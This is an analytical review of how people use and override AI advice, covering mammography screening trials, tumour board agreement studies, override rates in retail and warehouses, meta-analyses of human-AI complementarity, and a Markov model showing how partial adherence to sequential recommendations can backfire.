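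The figures could also mean that the panel recalled only the most obvious cases, because a panel that does this will find cancer in a large share of them, whether a radiologist or the AI flagged them. The researchers, quoted in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, a news report for radiologists, acknowledge that the AI system may have flagged signs that are "less obvious for a radiologist". The panel did not recall 1,800 women whom only the AI had flagged, and we would need to know how many of them had cancer to tell the explanations apart. The trial's analysis of interval cancers was still to come when the follow-up appeared.

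The British and German results offer weak, conflicting evidence on whether the Swedish panels missed many detectable cancers. In London, arbitrators dismissed some AI warnings about women who did have cancer. In Germany, consensus meetings recalled 17 per cent of women flagged only by the software, nearly four times the Swedish rate, but found 1.2 cancers per 100 discussions, about the same as in Sweden. If the Swedish panels had been missing many detectable cancers, the German panels might have found more, because they recalled women more readily. However, the two programmes used different software and the comparison is based on 10 and 19 cancers, so it can't settle the question.

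The Swedish figures are more informative about cases that the AI system did not flag. Cases flagged by radiologists but not by the AI system led to 623 recalls, almost half the total, and only 18 of those women had cancer. A panel that gave more weight to the absence of an AI flag could have spared many healthy women a recall. A rule against recalling anyone without an AI flag would have spared all 605 healthy women in this group but missed the 18 cancers.

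No woman in the trial had her mammogram read by only one radiologist and the AI system. The result for that pairing, like the German one, was calculated afterwards by selecting among the readers' flags. All three readers flagged 484 women. Without one of the radiologists, the panel would have seen flags for these women from only the other radiologist and the AI system, a combination that led to a recall only 38.6 per cent of the time in the trial. The panel might still have recalled most of them, because their mammograms probably looked more suspicious, but the trial did not test this.

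Capio Sankt Görans Hospital in Stockholm has since replaced one of the two radiologists in routine screening with AI. Nicholls reports in *One AI, one radiologist* that the hospital now has fewer false positives and detects more cancers. These results are reassuring, given the fear that recalls would drop.

### Simulated arbitrators who respond to AI

Most earlier evaluations simulated the arbitrator's decisions, using old records or an assumed fixed accuracy. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, for example, predicted that arbitrations would rise from 3.3 to 12.3 per cent of cases and that workload would fall by 30 to 45 per cent. Workload can be predicted from the initial opinions alone, but predictions about cancer detection depend on the compliance assumption.

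Researchers in the Australian state of Victoria made that assumption explicit and varied it. They simulated several protocols on 149,105 past screening episodes. In one, an AI system replaced one of the two readers, and a simulated arbitrator settled disagreements as accurately as real arbitrators had. This protocol had a sensitivity of 82.3 per cent, compared with 79.8 per cent for the existing human protocol. It found 33 more cancers and led to 354 fewer unnecessary recalls.

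The researchers then let the arbitrator switch to the AI system's answer in some of the cases where they disagreed. In one version the arbitrator switched only when the system was right, in another only when it was wrong, and in a third regardless of who was right. The effect of indiscriminate switching is easy to calculate. A case reaches the arbitrator only when the radiologist and the AI system disagree, so an arbitrator who always sided with the system would make every final decision the same as the system's. The system alone had a sensitivity of 75.0 per cent. If the arbitrator switches in a share p of disagreements with the system, sensitivity is

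S(p) = (1 − p) × 82.3 + p × 75.0.

This falls to 79.8 per cent, the level of the human protocol, when p is about 0.34. The simulation gave a similar figure, roughly 30 per cent. There can therefore be a good deal of over-reliance before the new protocol becomes worse than the human one.

The Australian simulation did not include arbitrators who lean away from the AI system, as those in London and Stockholm may have done. The same reasoning covers this case. An arbitrator who always sided with the radiologist would reduce the protocol to a single human reader, and the average radiologist in Victoria had a sensitivity of 66.3 per cent. If the arbitrator abandons the AI system's side in a share q of the cases where she would otherwise have taken it,

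S(q) = (1 − q) × 82.3 + q × 66.3,

which falls to 79.8 per cent when q is only about 0.16. With these numbers, under-reliance uses up the protocol's advantage about twice as fast as over-reliance. The formula treats all cancers alike, though, and real arbitrators are more likely to dismiss a warning about a faint spot than one about an obvious lump.

Indiscriminately switching to the AI's answer can help in one protocol and do harm in another. When a single radiologist read each mammogram with AI advice, this habit improved the simulated results, because the AI system was better than the average radiologist. When the system instead assigned each case to one or two readers and advised all of them, the results depended heavily on whether the readers could recognise its mistakes. Sensitivity was 3.4 points higher than under the human protocol if readers adopted half of the system's valid corrections,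 and almost 7 points lower if they adopted half of its errors.

Choosing a realistic value for p or q is difficult. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. They strongly over-relied on this advice. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced readers and from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced ones. These readers worked alone, and they had grounds for trust because the first ten suggestions had all been right. The arbitrators in London, by contrast, worked in pairs and examined the images before they saw the AI system's boxes.

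Readers may also behave differently because they know they are in an experiment. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists without AI took part in a reading study of 758 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. They flagged 59 per cent, whereas radiologists had flagged only 34 per cent of the same mammograms in ordinary screening. The London study did not have such an unnaturally high share of cancers, since 8,148 of its 8,732 arbitrations concerned women without cancer. But its decisions did not affect patients, so they may still differ from decisions in a clinic.

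The results of a randomised trial reflect what readers actually do, so researchers don't have to guess how they will behave. In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI system sent lower-risk mammograms to one reader and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent with ordinary double reading, while specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups. This is much stronger evidence of a benefit than any simulation, but it applies to that protocol and those readers. A programme that wants AI to replace a reader before arbitration still has to find out how its own arbitrators will behave.

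### Tumour boards and the problem with agreement

A tumour board usually includes surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists. Since researchers rarely learn whether the board chose the best treatment, most studies measure only how often an AI system agrees with it. *Artificial intelligence in multidisciplinary tumor boards enhancing decision making and clinical outcomes* (2025) reports that agreement is usually 70 to 90 per cent. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 59 studies that compared AI systems with boards, other clinical decisions or guidelines, and reports agreement ranging from 23.2 to 99 per cent.

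How often an AI system agrees with a medical board is a poor guide to its accuracy. Suppose a board chooses between two treatments and picks the better one for 80 patients in 100, and the system agrees with the board on 80 of the 100. If the board is right in all 20 disagreements, the system is right for only 60 patients. If the system is right in all 20, it is right for all 100. The same agreement rate can therefore come from a poor system or a perfect one, and a system that is more accurate than the board has to disagree with it sometimes.

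*Chat GPT Performance in Multi-Disciplinary Boards* (Dogan, Bartin and colleagues, 2025) shows how these studies work. Between November 2024 and January 2025, the researchers gave GPT-4o written summaries of 100 patients whom a board in Van, Turkey, had discussed. The board never saw GPT-4o's answers. The researchers sorted the recommendations into broad categories, such as surgery or treatment to shrink the tumour before surgery, so GPT-4o's plan could count as a match with the board's even if the drugs differed.

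They report a "concordance rate of 76.4%", but this figure is actually Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. If p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

The paper's breakdown of decisions implies that the model and the board made the same decision for 84 of the 100 patients. They would have agreed on about 32 by chance, because both chose the same two categories most of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32), or about 0.76. A reader who compares this "76.4%" with another study's raw percentage will underestimate the model's agreement.

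Some of the mismatches look like errors by the model. It recommended surgery for a patient with pancreatic cancer whom the board considered inoperable because the tumour had grown into blood vessels. In another case, it recommended other treatment before surgery, while the board chose to operate immediately because a stomach tumour was causing an obstruction. But the paper has no independent judgement of who was right, or of whether the board was right when the two agreed.

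Agreement can also change when the AI system stays the same. Wu and colleagues describe a South Korean study of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked treatments using American guidelines and specialists' advice. For patients with metastatic bowel cancer, the system's agreement with the board fell from 64.2 to 20.3 per cent after Korean insurance began to pay for newer biological drugs. The doctors adopted the drugs, but the system still ranked older chemotherapy first. Agreement had been higher before the change largely because patients could not get the better treatment.

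In an Indian study that Dogan and colleagues summarise, a breast cancer board's agreement with Watson rose from 73 to 93 per cent when the board re-reviewed old cases without knowing the system's answers. The board's original decisions went back as far as 2014, and treatment had changed since. But the board re-reviewed only the cases in which it had disagreed with Watson, so agreement could not have fallen. A fair test would also have included some cases where they had agreed.

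Agreement rates also depend on how a study defines agreement. Watson sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended", and many studies counted either of the first two as a match. In one Chinese study of lung cancer, total agreement was 85 per cent, but Watson had rated the board's choice "recommended" in only 35 per cent of cases and "for consideration" in 50 per cent.

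Without random assignment, comparing survival can't establish whether following Watson's advice helps patients live longer. Wu and colleagues cite a stomach cancer study in which patients whose treatment matched the advice lived for an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the others. But doctors are more likely to depart from standard advice when a patient is frail or has an advanced or unusual cancer, and such patients tend to die sooner whatever treatment they receive. Even careful statistical adjustment can't rule out that this explains the difference.

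The models in these studies are also old. Wu and colleagues searched the literature in February 2025, and 26 of the 59 studies they reviewed tested Watson. Fifteen tested language models, many of them ChatGPT running GPT-3.5. The newest were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, all from 2024. Their scores are weak evidence of how well models available at the end of 2026 would perform. Testing newer models in the same way would update the scores but would not show whether the models help boards choose better treatments.

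### When the board sees the advice

We can't infer from agreement between two separate decisions how a board will decide once it knows the AI system's recommendation. The board might ignore the advice, adopt it, or use it to settle an argument among its members. Wu and colleagues include one American study that measured how individual oncologists responded to Watson's advice on breast cancer. Breast cancer specialists chose a treatment that Watson supported 80.8 per cent of the time, both with and without the advice. The figure rose with the advice from 60.7 to 88.5 per cent among oncologists who specialised in blood cancers, and from 62.5 to 87.9 per cent among breast cancer novices.

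The advice therefore influenced the people who knew least about the disease, which is sensible if the advice is good. A board includes both specialists in the disease and members from other fields. If a specialist disagrees with the AI system and several colleagues from other fields side with it, the system could shift the majority without persuading the person best placed to judge. The experiment tested oncologists individually, so it cannot show how often this would happen or whether the specialist would prevail.

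Boards have used simpler software in real meetings. In France, the share of breast cancer decisions that followed guidelines rose from 79.2 to 93.4 per cent after boards introduced OncoDoc2, which leads doctors through a decision tree based on those guidelines. This shows that software can change what a board decides, but not that patients benefited, since a guideline may not suit someone with several other illnesses.

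A simulation published in July 2026 gave boards predictions from a machine-learning model. Four hospitals in Denmark and Norway each held four mock meetings on bowel cancer, with their usual specialists in their usual rooms. The model estimated each patient's risk of dying within a year of surgery and assigned the patient to one of four risk groups. Each board saw this result in two of its four meetings. Together, the boards made 96 decisions about 24 patients.

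The hospital seems to have influenced the board's recommendation more than the model did for some patients. For one patient, two boards recommended surgery and two recommended immunotherapy. The hospitals split the same way for another patient, even though each board had a different form of support than it had for the first. An AI system that recommended immunotherapy for both patients would have matched only two of the four boards.

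A risk estimate can dominate a meeting. In one discussion, a patient with a bleeding bowel tumour was in the model's highest-risk group, and many members began to question whether to operate. Most of the team changed its mind after a surgeon pointed out that the bleeding was dangerous and removing the tumour would stop it. In interviews, clinicians insisted on being free to overrule the model, and one worried that people would question it less after using it every day.

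The simulation mainly measured what clinicians thought of the tools, and most liked them. The 24 cases came from real patients who had undergone surgery at least a year earlier, so their one-year survival was already known. Researchers could use such cases to test whether boards estimate risk more accurately with the model than without it, but they would need far more than 24.

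## How often do people follow AI advice, and does following it help?

In the Danish and Norwegian simulation, clinicians insisted on being free to overrule the model. Companies can measure how often people overrule a model and how much this hurts performance, because the effect on sales or packing times is soon visible.

### Overrides in shops and warehouses

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, studied a retailer of replacement car parts whose merchants could override a data-driven decision tool. The merchants overrode it 71.24 per cent of the time, according to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, and their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent.

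Overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones. A tool that learns from past sales has little data on a new part, while a merchant may have heard why garages are asking for it. For a part that has sold steadily for ten years, the records probably contain most of what the merchant knows. On these results, the retailer would have done better to allow overrides only for growing products, if it could identify them in advance.

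Workers in the warehouses of Alibaba, a Chinese online retailer, overrode their software far less often. The software told them which box to use for each order and how to pack it, and they departed from its instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*). Some switched to a smaller box because they could see that goods such as coats would fit once folded or compressed, which the software did not take into account. Others switched to a larger box, perhaps because careful packing takes effort. On the whole, the departures increased packing time.

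Sun and colleagues then trained a model to predict which orders workers would move to a larger box, and changed the recommendations for those orders. In a randomised experiment, the share of these orders that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent, and average packing time for them fell by 4.5 per cent.

The two override rates are hard to compare because a merchant can adjust a forecast slightly, while a packer either uses the recommended box or doesn't. Adherence to human advice can also be low. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a World Health Organization estimate that patients with chronic illnesses follow only about half of their long-term treatment.

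### Why people override

The best reason to override a system's advice is having relevant information that the system didn't use. The packers who folded coats had such information, and so did the London arbitrators when they could compare a mammogram with an earlier one. Such an override is useful if the extra information matters to the decision and the person doesn't give it too much weight.

People may also have goals other than those the software optimizes for. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a study by Ibanez and colleagues in which doctors reordered their tasks to group similar ones. This spared them the effort of switching between kinds of work but may have lowered their productivity in the long run. Whether such an override is useful depends on whose goals should count. If a larger box saves a packer from a strained wrist, the employer may have good reason to accept the cost,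 and the fault lies in software that optimized only for the box's volume.

A third reason people don't follow AI advice is distrust. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues described algorithm aversion, a tendency to avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms are more accurate than people. Distrust is useful if past mistakes help to predict the next one. A radiologist who has seen an AI system mistake surgical scars for tumours should doubt it when it flags a scar, but those mistakes give her much less reason to doubt its other flags.

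Distrust can also persist because people never find out that they were wrong. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet summarise De Véricourt and Gurkan's analysis of a doctor who decides whether to take a biopsy and learns the truth only if she takes one. When she overrules a machine's recommendation to take a biopsy, she doesn't find out whether the machine was right. In some situations, even a perfectly rational doctor would never learn how good the machine is and would go on overruling it some of the time.

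Finally, people may be too confident in their own judgement. This is hard to separate from distrust, because both lead people to keep their own answer. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements on matters such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and reoffending. When people's first answer was wrong and the AI system's was right, they switched in only 34 per cent of cases. Other people who judged the same cases without seeing the AI system's answer were right 71 per cent of the time. Most of these cases were therefore not too hard for people in general, although those who got them wrong may have been less skilled.

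Holding on to one's answer helps when the AI system is wrong. People whose first answer was right kept it in 80 per cent of such cases, while only 47 per cent of the others got them right. But the AI systems were right 77 per cent of the time, so holding on to one's answer lowered accuracy overall. Berger and colleagues calculated that accuracy would be 4.45 percentage points higher if the AI system answered independently instead of giving advice, and a second person settled any disagreement. That would require a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the task. The calculation assumes that people who know they are settling a disagreement would judge as they do alone.

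Overrides that come from overconfidence help only by luck. Of the four reasons, only private information should make people override the AI system more often when it is wrong than when it is right, unless they happen to distrust it mainly in the cases where it is wrong.

### How much advice changes decisions

Companies usually log overrides, whereas medical researchers often report agreement with the AI system. People can agree with a system far more often than it influences them. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed four studies with 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions, most of them about endoscopy videos. In all four studies, clinicians gave their own answer before seeing the system's. Their final decisions matched the system's 79 per cent of the time, but they had changed their first answer to match it in only 7 per cent of cases.

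Agreement with the AI system was almost the same in two of the studies, at 71 per cent for knee scans and 72 per cent for spinal X-rays. Yet radiologists changed their answer to match the AI system's in 3 per cent of the knee cases, while orthopaedists did so in 19 per cent of the spinal cases. A hospital that measured only agreement would have missed this difference. Most of the AI systems were simulated and no patient was affected, so the rates may differ in a clinic.

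Advice can have just as little effect on decisions about money. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 400 participants chose a pension portfolio and received an AI recommendation. The experiment measured how far each portfolio was from the recommendation before and after participants received it. For every extra unit of distance beforehand, 0.925 units remained afterward. Adding a written rationale to the recommendation made no detectable difference.

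### Right and wrong adherence, right and wrong overrides

To find out whether following advice helps, we need to know how often people follow it and whether the advice they follow is right. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, sort decisions into four types. A person can follow right advice (right adherence), follow wrong advice (wrong adherence), override wrong advice (right override) or override right advice (wrong override). The final decision is correct after right adherence or right override.

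Consider a yes/no task in which an AI system is right 70 per cent of the time. Suppose a person follows its advice in a share A of cases, without any regard to whether it is correct. Overriding means giving the opposite answer, which is right exactly when the AI system is wrong. The person's accuracy is therefore

0.7 × A + 0.3 × (1 − A) = 0.3 + 0.4A.

The table shows what this means for 100 cases.

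| Outcome | Final decision | 60% adherence | 90% adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right adherence | Correct | 42 | 63 |
| Right override | Correct | 12 | 3 |
| Wrong adherence | Wrong | 18 | 27 |
| Wrong override | Wrong | 28 | 7 |
| **Total correct** | | **54** | **66** |

Accuracy rises from 54 to 66 per cent, although the person is no better at telling good advice from bad and catches only 3 of the AI system's mistakes instead of 12. If adding an explanation to each recommendation had caused this improvement, it would have done so only by making her more compliant, though a designer might conclude that it had sharpened her judgement. Replacing her with the AI system would have raised accuracy further, to 70 per cent.

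A more discerning person could be much more accurate at the same adherence level. At 60 per cent adherence, accuracy can be anywhere from 30 to 90 per cent, depending on which recommendations the person follows. At 90 per cent adherence, the range narrows to between 60 and 80 per cent, because overriding only ten recommendations in 100 can't change accuracy very much. Below 40 per cent adherence, nobody can be more accurate than this AI system, because they must override too many correct recommendations.

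The simplest test of discernment is to compare how often people follow right advice with how often they follow wrong advice. The example above was constructed so that the two rates are identical. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment, records adherence separately for each. In *Beyond AI advice*, people who initially disagreed with the AI system switched to its answer 34 per cent of the time when it was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong, which shows some discernment but not much.

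The four outcomes can be counted only when a decision has a right answer, which a merchant's forecast or a packer's choice of box doesn't always have. Even when there is a right answer, few researchers have reported the four outcomes. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) searched the literature since 2018 for experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately. They found 22, after excluding studies that reported only accuracy, agreement or how often people switched answers.

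### Comparing people and AI with the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest summary of the experimental evidence. It combines 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95 per cent of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after receiving input from an AI.

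These experiments measured performance in different ways, such as accuracy, errors or quality. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g:

g = J × (mean performance together − mean performance of the baseline) / standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how much performance varies, and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small-sample bias. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across participants, a g of −0.23 means that people with AI score about 2.3 points below the baseline.

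Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people and AI systems working together did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (95 per cent confidence interval for g −0.39 to −0.07), but better than people alone (g = 0.64). So AI advice usually helped people, but on average an organisation would have got better results by using only the stronger of the two. The 0.64 may be somewhat too high, because there were signs that researchers were more likely to publish studies in which AI helped.

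The results varied enormously between experiments. When people were better than the AI system, working together improved on both (g = 0.46). When the AI system was better, people dragged it down (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used AI systems with the same accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
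|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust AI advice. For example, someone who knows birds can see when the AI system has confused two species, while a person who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for judging whether the system is wrong.

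The search covered studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, so the averages describe systems that are now several generations old, and the g of −0.23 may not apply to the models of late 2026. The comparison between tasks may be more likely to still hold, and it is not encouraging for people who want to improve on today's systems, because AI now outperforms people in many more tasks. People and AI may also do better together when they create something, such as a text or an image, than when they choose from a set of options. The average for creative tasks was positive (0.19), but it came from only 34 of the 370 results and could be due to chance.

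### When people improve on the AI system

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out exactly what complementarity requires. Suppose a person answers first, then sees the AI system's answer. If the two agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, the person chooses between them. The final decision can then differ from the AI system's only through an override, so

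accuracy together − accuracy of AI = share of right overrides − share of wrong overrides.

It can differ from the person's first answer only when she switches to the AI system's answer, so

accuracy together − accuracy of person = share of right switches − share of wrong switches.

Complementarity requires a person to override the AI system more often when it is wrong than when it is right, and to switch to its answer more often when that corrects her mistake than when it introduces one. The averages in *Beyond AI advice* meet only the second condition. They imply roughly 10 correct and 14 incorrect overrides in every 100 cases, but 7 correct and 3 incorrect switches. This matches the pattern in the meta-analysis, where people with AI advice did better than people alone but not better than AI alone.

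Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi applied their conditions to seven sets of clinical data, six of them from the four studies in *Under what influence*. The two columns on the right are calculated from their published counts.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Switched to right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
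| Bowel bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
| Bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Colitis severity | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |

Clinicians and AI achieved complementarity only in the last three tasks, the same three in which clinicians were more accurate than the AI system. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi suggest that the other four show a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI system discourages people from correcting it.

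Their own counts point to a different explanation, which is that clinicians in the four failures resisted right advice as well as wrong advice. They resisted wrong advice 85 to 91 per cent of the time, so the AI system had hardly discouraged them from doing so. In the knee study, radiologists overrode the AI system correctly 202 times and wrongly 238 times.

Rejecting correct advice does more harm when the AI system is more accurate, because the system is right in more of the disagreements. In the bleeding task, clinicians and the AI system disagreed in 1,510 cases, and the system was right in 1,025 of them. Clinicians correctly overrode the system in 410 cases. To do better than the system alone, they would have had to reject its correct advice less than 40 per cent of the time (410 ÷ 1,025), but they rejected it 63 per cent of the time. They could have missed this threshold without becoming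 any less willing to correct the system.

The spinal X-ray study shows how much can be gained when people do both things well, but it involved only seven orthopaedists and 12 images. They also sometimes abandoned their answer even when the AI system had given the same one, which the simple equations above don't allow for. The colorectal study is larger, with 21 endoscopists and 504 video clips, and used a real AI tool. Its gain over the endoscopists alone was about 3 points.

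Even a person with perfect judgement can't choose the right answer if both she and the AI system are wrong. Suppose each is right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 4 per cent of cases, and choosing well between their answers could bring accuracy to 96 per cent. If they always err on the same cases, accuracy stays at 80 per cent. In a related argument, *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) presents a model in which, once errors overlap too much, no rule for combining two answers and their confidence scores can beat the better of the two decision-makers. The argument doesn't cover conversations in which a person and an AI system arrive at an answer that neither had at first.

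Overlapping errors were not the main obstacle in the clinical studies. In the knee study, the radiologist and the AI system were both wrong in only about 5 per cent of cases. Choosing the correct answer whenever either of them had it would have given an accuracy of about 95 per cent, but the radiologists reached 77 per cent.

### Learning when to override

Attempts to help people judge when to follow AI advice have had mixed results. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, interventions such as explanations improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Almost all the studies tested novices. Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing explanations or the AI system's confidence made no significant difference on average.

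Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that most experiments gave people no chance to learn. They reanalysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that a typical experiment had one session of 30 cases and no practice. Only ten papers included conditions in which participants were told the right answer after each case.

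When participants received explanations without such feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When they received both, the combination tended to do better (g = 0.30, 95 per cent credible interval −0.18 to 0.48). This makes sense, because explanations can help people recognise the AI system's weaknesses only if they learn when it was wrong. But the positive figure is based on 24 results, and no study in the reanalysis randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways.

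Brief feedback may not be enough for a harder task. Feedback seems to have helped the quiz experts choose between their AI teammates, but the London arbitrators still struggled to pick out correct warnings after their practice cases.

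## What happens when advice built for full compliance is only partly followed?

Designers usually assume that people will follow their advice, but if people keep overriding good advice even after practice, designers can still change it. The assumption is often harmless for a single decision, because an ignored recommendation changes nothing. But many recommendations are steps in a plan, and a person who follows only some of the steps can end up worse off than someone who ignores the plan. For example, a driver who takes a navigation app's short cut through an unfamiliar village, then turns by instinct at the next junction, may arrive later than one who stayed on the main road.

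### A model of partial adherence

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet study this problem with a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions. In each period the world is in one of several states, such as a patient's condition. The decision-maker chooses an action, which determines how likely each state is in the next period. Each period also brings a reward, and later rewards count for less. A reward t periods from now is multiplied by λᵗ, where the discount factor λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, a reward of 1 is worth 0.5 if it arrives next period and 0.25 if it arrives the period after. The return of a policy is the expected sum of its discounted rewards.

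The decision-maker has a baseline policy, π_base, and receives a recommended policy, π_alg. What she actually does is a mixture of the two, the effective policy:

π_eff = θ × π_alg + (1 − θ) × π_base,

where θ is the adherence level. She may therefore follow the plan at one step and abandon it at the next.

### Five states and a trap

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet illustrate the danger with a five-state example. They suggest that state 2 could represent a newly introduced treatment, and the other labels in the table extend that idea.

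| State | Reward per period | Habit leads to | Advice leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Patient arrives | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2. On the new drug | 0.1 | 5 | 4 |
| 3. On the old drug | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Stable | 1 | stays in 4 | stays in 4 |
| 5. Complications | −1 | stays in 5 | stays in 5 |

Let λ be 0.5. If a doctor follows her habits, she prescribes the old drug and the patient is stable from the second period after arrival. The return is 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + … = 0.5. If she follows all the advice, the patient becomes stable just as soon, and the first period after arrival adds 0.1, or 0.05 after discounting. The return is then 0.55, so following all the advice is better.

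Now suppose that she follows each recommendation with probability θ. With probability 1 − θ, she prescribes the old drug and earns 0.5. With probability θ, she prescribes the new one and earns 0.05, but then she needs to follow the advice a second time. If she does, the patient becomes stable, which is worth 0.5. If she falls back on her habits, the patient develops complications, which are worth −0.5. The expected return is

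(1 − θ) × 0.5 + θ × [0.05 + θ × 0.5 − (1 − θ) × 0.5] = 0.5 + θ(θ − 0.95).

| Adherence level | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.275 | 0.35 | 0.455 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

A doctor who follows the advice 90 per cent of the time averages 0.455 per patient, less than if she had ignored it. Out of 100 patients, 10 get the old drug, 81 get the new drug and the right follow-up, and 9 get the new drug and the wrong follow-up. Compared with the old drug, the 81 gain 0.05 each, about 4 in total, while the 9 lose 0.95 each, about 8.5 in total.

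A doctor who always prescribes the old drug never has to manage a patient on the new one, so her habits were not a problem before. If she follows the advice to prescribe the new drug but then manages the patient by habit, she does it badly. The designer overlooked this by assuming that she would follow the advice at that stage too.

The formula also shows that the advice helps only if θ is above 0.95. Later in their paper, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give the threshold for recommending the new drug as 1 − 0.1(1 − λ)/λ, which is 0.9 here. That expression omits a factor of 2 in the denominator. The correct threshold is 1 − 0.1(1 − λ)/(2λ), or 0.95. A hospital with an adherence level of 0.92 that used the printed threshold would recommend the new drug and earn 0.472, less than before.

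A single adherence level can also hide where the problem lies. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet extend their model to adherence that differs between states, since doctors may be more inclined to disregard an algorithm when a patient is in a critical condition. If the doctor follows the first recommendation with probability θ₁ and the second with probability θ₂, the return in the example becomes

0.5 + θ₁(θ₂ − 0.95).

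Whether the advice helps now depends entirely on θ₂. If doctors accept the new drug 99 per cent of the time but follow the advice on managing it only 80 per cent of the time, the return is 0.35. A training campaign that persuaded more doctors to prescribe the drug, without changing how they manage it, would lower the return.

### How large the loss can be

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the loss has no upper limit. For any adherence level strictly between 0 and 1, and any amount, there is a decision problem in which advice designed for full compliance does worse than the baseline policy by at least that amount. Their proof uses the same five states and lets λ approach 1, so that the distant future counts almost as much as the present. With λ = 0.99, full adherence would raise the return from 98.01 to 98.11, but the return falls to 96.2 at 99 per cent adherence and to 80.5 at 90 per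 cent. The doctor would have to follow the advice more than 99.9 per cent of the time to benefit.

This is a worst-case result, and the example was built to produce it. The absolute loss grows mainly because rewards add up over a longer future. The loss in these five states never exceeds half the baseline return.

Two simulations, though still simplified, better illustrate what might happen in less contrived problems. In one, a machine wears out and its operator can wait or repair it. In the other, a doctor chooses a low, medium or high dose for a patient whose condition can improve or worsen. The table compares advice designed for full compliance with the best advice for the actual adherence level.

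| Problem | Baseline policy | Largest loss from assuming full compliance | Full-compliance advice is still best if adherence is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Never repair | 13.3% | 88% |
| Patient | Always a low dose | 6.5% | 82% |
| Patient | Always a medium dose | 1.0% | 51% |
| Patient | Always a high dose | close to 0% | 20% |

The same advice can therefore be safe or risky, depending on what the doctor does when she ignores it. Falling back on a high dose protects the patient from the worst outcomes, while falling back on a low dose leaves a deteriorating patient exposed to them. Designers need to know what people do when they ignore advice, as well as how often they follow it.

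The trap cannot arise when one decision has no effect on the next. For example, a radiologist's decision about one woman's mammogram doesn't change what the next woman's mammogram shows, so the best recommendation is the same at every adherence level. If she follows good advice at random, her results will fall between her baseline and what full adherence would achieve. She can still do worse than her baseline if she tends to follow the advice when it is wrong. The five-state problem is a greater concern for treatment plans, stock control and other settings where each choice determines later options.

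### When partial adherence helps

Habits can also rescue a bad plan. In a second version of the example, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet change the reward in state 5. Their formula implies that it now pays 3 per period, so the doctor's usual way of managing patients leads to an excellent outcome once they are on the new drug. The recommended plan still sends them to state 4. With λ = 0.5, the return is

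0.5 + 1.05θ − θ².

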